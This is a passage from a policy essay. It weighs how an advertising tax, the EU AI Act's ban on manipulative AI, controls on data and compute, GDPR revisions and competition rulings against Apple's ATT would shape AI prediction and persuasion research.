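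At a 50 percent tax rate, both projects would lose money, and the company would have to find customers other than advertisers. It might still predict behaviour. A streaming service funded by subscriptions, for example, wants to know which films people will watch and who is about to cancel. Acemoglu and Johnson would probably still count the change as progress, since the company would no longer be selling its users' attention. But the tax would change the purpose of the predictions and might leave the ability to make them much as it was.

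It is also uncertain how many companies would switch. Hardly any apps began charging users after ATT, when advertising revenue fell by about a fifth. A tax that took half of that revenue would push companies much harder, but some platforms might pass part of it on to the shops that advertise by raising their advertising prices.

### A ban on manipulative systems

The EU has already banned some manipulation by AI. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, forbids systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Fines can reach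 €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Few of the systems in the persuasion experiments would clearly meet all of these conditions. A chatbot that openly argues for a charge on drivers and gives accurate facts isn't deceiving anyone. If a third of its facts were wrong, the argument for a breach would be stronger, but somebody would still have to show significant harm from the change in opinion. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. For most advertising companies, the ban is therefore much closer to the 3 percent row in the table than to the 50 percent row.

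The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. A company may develop a highly persuasive model, measure its effect on volunteers, and sell it for purposes that the ban doesn't cover. The ban can still discourage research by making the results less valuable. But developers can keep the capability if it has enough lawful uses, much as game studios kept targeted advertising by moving from children's games to games for teenagers.

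Bans are easier to enforce when the forbidden thing is easy to recognise. In June 2026, members of the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). An inspector can test such an app with one picture. A regulator would need an experiment with a comparison group to show that a chatbot changes people's decisions, and would still have to decide whether the persuasion was manipulative.

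The ban has one clear advantage over a data rule: it applies however the system works. A company that manipulates people without using any personal data still breaks the law. This matters more for persuasion than for advertising, because personal information added little to chatbots' persuasiveness.

### Control over training data and over chips

King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, argue that privacy laws already regulate AI to some extent because developers need so much data, but that these laws are too weak. They recommend that companies collect data only from people who opt in, as under ATT. They also want rules for the whole AI data supply chain, and intermediaries that would negotiate with companies on behalf of many people. Intermediaries could help with Clara's problem, since she and her friends could refuse together. However, King and Meinhardt mainly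 want to protect privacy, and a model trained only on data from willing people can still predict what others will do.

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, treat data as a way to control dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. Among other measures, they propose that:

- people who publish data plant unique strings in it, called canary tokens, so that a model which repeats one reveals what it was trained on
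- developers filter harmful material out of their training data
- developers and data sellers report what their datasets contain
- companies protect valuable datasets from theft
- data sellers check who their customers are

Filtering has the best evidence, from the experiment that kept hazardous biology out of a model. Checks on customers would matter most for rare data that is expensive to collect, such as tens of thousands of conversations with a record of how much each person changed their mind. These checks would have little effect on Meta, which collects most of its own data.

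Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that data is hard to control, since companies can share it, copy it and increasingly generate substitutes. Computing hardware has none of these weaknesses. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that large computing clusters are easy to detect and measure, that governments can deny access to chips, and that only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. A chip can also be in only one place at a time, whereas Microsoft could not get its face photographs back after 2019 because other people had copies.

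But a chip can train any kind of model. A limit on computing would slow Meta's advertising models along with its general AI models, and a cancer researcher might have to wait for the same hardware. An official who knows how much computing a company has used still doesn't know what the company built with it. Limiting computing is therefore a better way to reduce the volume of AI research than to steer it. A limit would also miss small projects such as Centaur, which needed only one chip to model people's choices in psychology experiments.

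Data is harder to contain, but it is often specific to a subject, so a rule about purchase histories affects shopping predictions far more than tumour detection. Data may be the best point of control when it is also rare and hard to replace, which tracking data is not.

### Will the GDPR stay as strict?

How companies respond to the GDPR depends partly on how long they expect it to last, and the EU's plans for it have been hard to predict. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that member states had explicitly opposed letting companies train AI on personal data under legitimate interest, but six months later member states agreed to allow it.

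Supporters and critics disagree about how much the new clause would permit. Cornelißen points out that a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, who would keep a right to object. Sensitive data, such as health records, could appear in training data only by accident, and a company that found any would have to delete it or, if it couldn't, keep it out of the model's answers. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from an Austrian privacy group, argues that the law already contains these safeguards and that the clause would in practice assume the company's interest comes first. noyb expects the largest platforms to gain most because they have decades of data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a blog post, recommends both the legitimate-interest clause and an exception for sensitive data that turns up incidentally.

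If noyb is right, the change would undo much of the GDPR's effect on AI research. The clause applies when a company uses AI, whatever the AI is for, so a system that predicts who will be persuaded by an advertisement would get the same legal advantage as one that reads X-rays.

A less prominent change in the member states' text, as Cornelißen explains it, is that records with codes in place of names would not count as personal data for a company that can't identify the people behind them. A developer could then buy coded purchase histories and train a model on general shopping patterns without the GDPR applying. It would need a legal basis only when it used the model on customers it can identify.

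The same text would still require consent for tracking across websites. It would let websites measure how well an advertisement performs without asking visitors, provided that the advertisement matches the content on the page and that nobody builds profiles or uses data from other sites. This would give page analysis a small advantage over behavioural prediction without officials having to forbid anything. The advantage may be too small to redirect much research, though, because measuring advertisements is a minor cost.

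Member states rejected the proposal that could have reduced tracking most. The European Commission wanted people to be able to refuse tracking once, in their browser, and have websites respect that choice. This would have brought something like ATT to the web. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany and France opposed it because they feared it would hurt European business. Websites would instead have to let people refuse in one click and wait at least four months before asking again.

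Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final text, and the European Parliament may change it considerably. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in early October that the camps in Parliament were still far apart (*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). A company planning its research for 2028 can't know which rules will apply.

### Competition rulings against ATT

A platform's own rule is easier to adopt than a law, but competition authorities can challenge it. The French authority fined Apple €150 million over App Tracking Transparency (ATT) in March 2025, and the Italian authority fined it €98.6 million that December. According to PPC Land, the French authority found that ATT was needlessly complicated and put small publishers at a disadvantage. The Italian case was about developers having to ask users for consent twice, once under privacy law and again under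 Apple's rule.

The German case, which led to the redesigned prompt, ended without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. The Bundeskartellamt's preliminary view was that Apple might be favouring its own services, because its prompt for its own personalised advertising encouraged people to agree, while the prompt it required from other companies encouraged them to refuse. Apple disputed this but agreed to change its own prompt as well, and to keep to the new terms for seven years under an independent monitor. Romania and Poland have also opened proceedings.

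The German authority accepts that Apple may protect privacy more strictly than the law requires, and objects only to unequal treatment. Apple could have met that objection by making its own prompt as discouraging as everyone else's. The settlement instead makes other companies' prompts less discouraging. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said the aim was a free and informed choice, not a higher rate of consent. Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, argues that the settlement will weaken people's protection by making them read publishers' sales talk before they can refuse.

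The average consent rate was already rising before the redesign, from 35 percent in early 2025 to 38 percent in early 2026, according to an industry report cited by PPC Land. If the new prompt raises it much further, predictions will recover some of their lost value without any new invention. The hypothetical company would return to prediction once its revenue loss fell from 10 percent to less than 2.8 percent.

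Apple may also have to pay damages for imposing the rule. ZAW (2026), the German advertising industry's association, says the German decision gives companies that lost money under ATT a substantial basis for claims. If such claims succeed, other platforms will have good reason not to impose similar rules, even if they want to protect their users.
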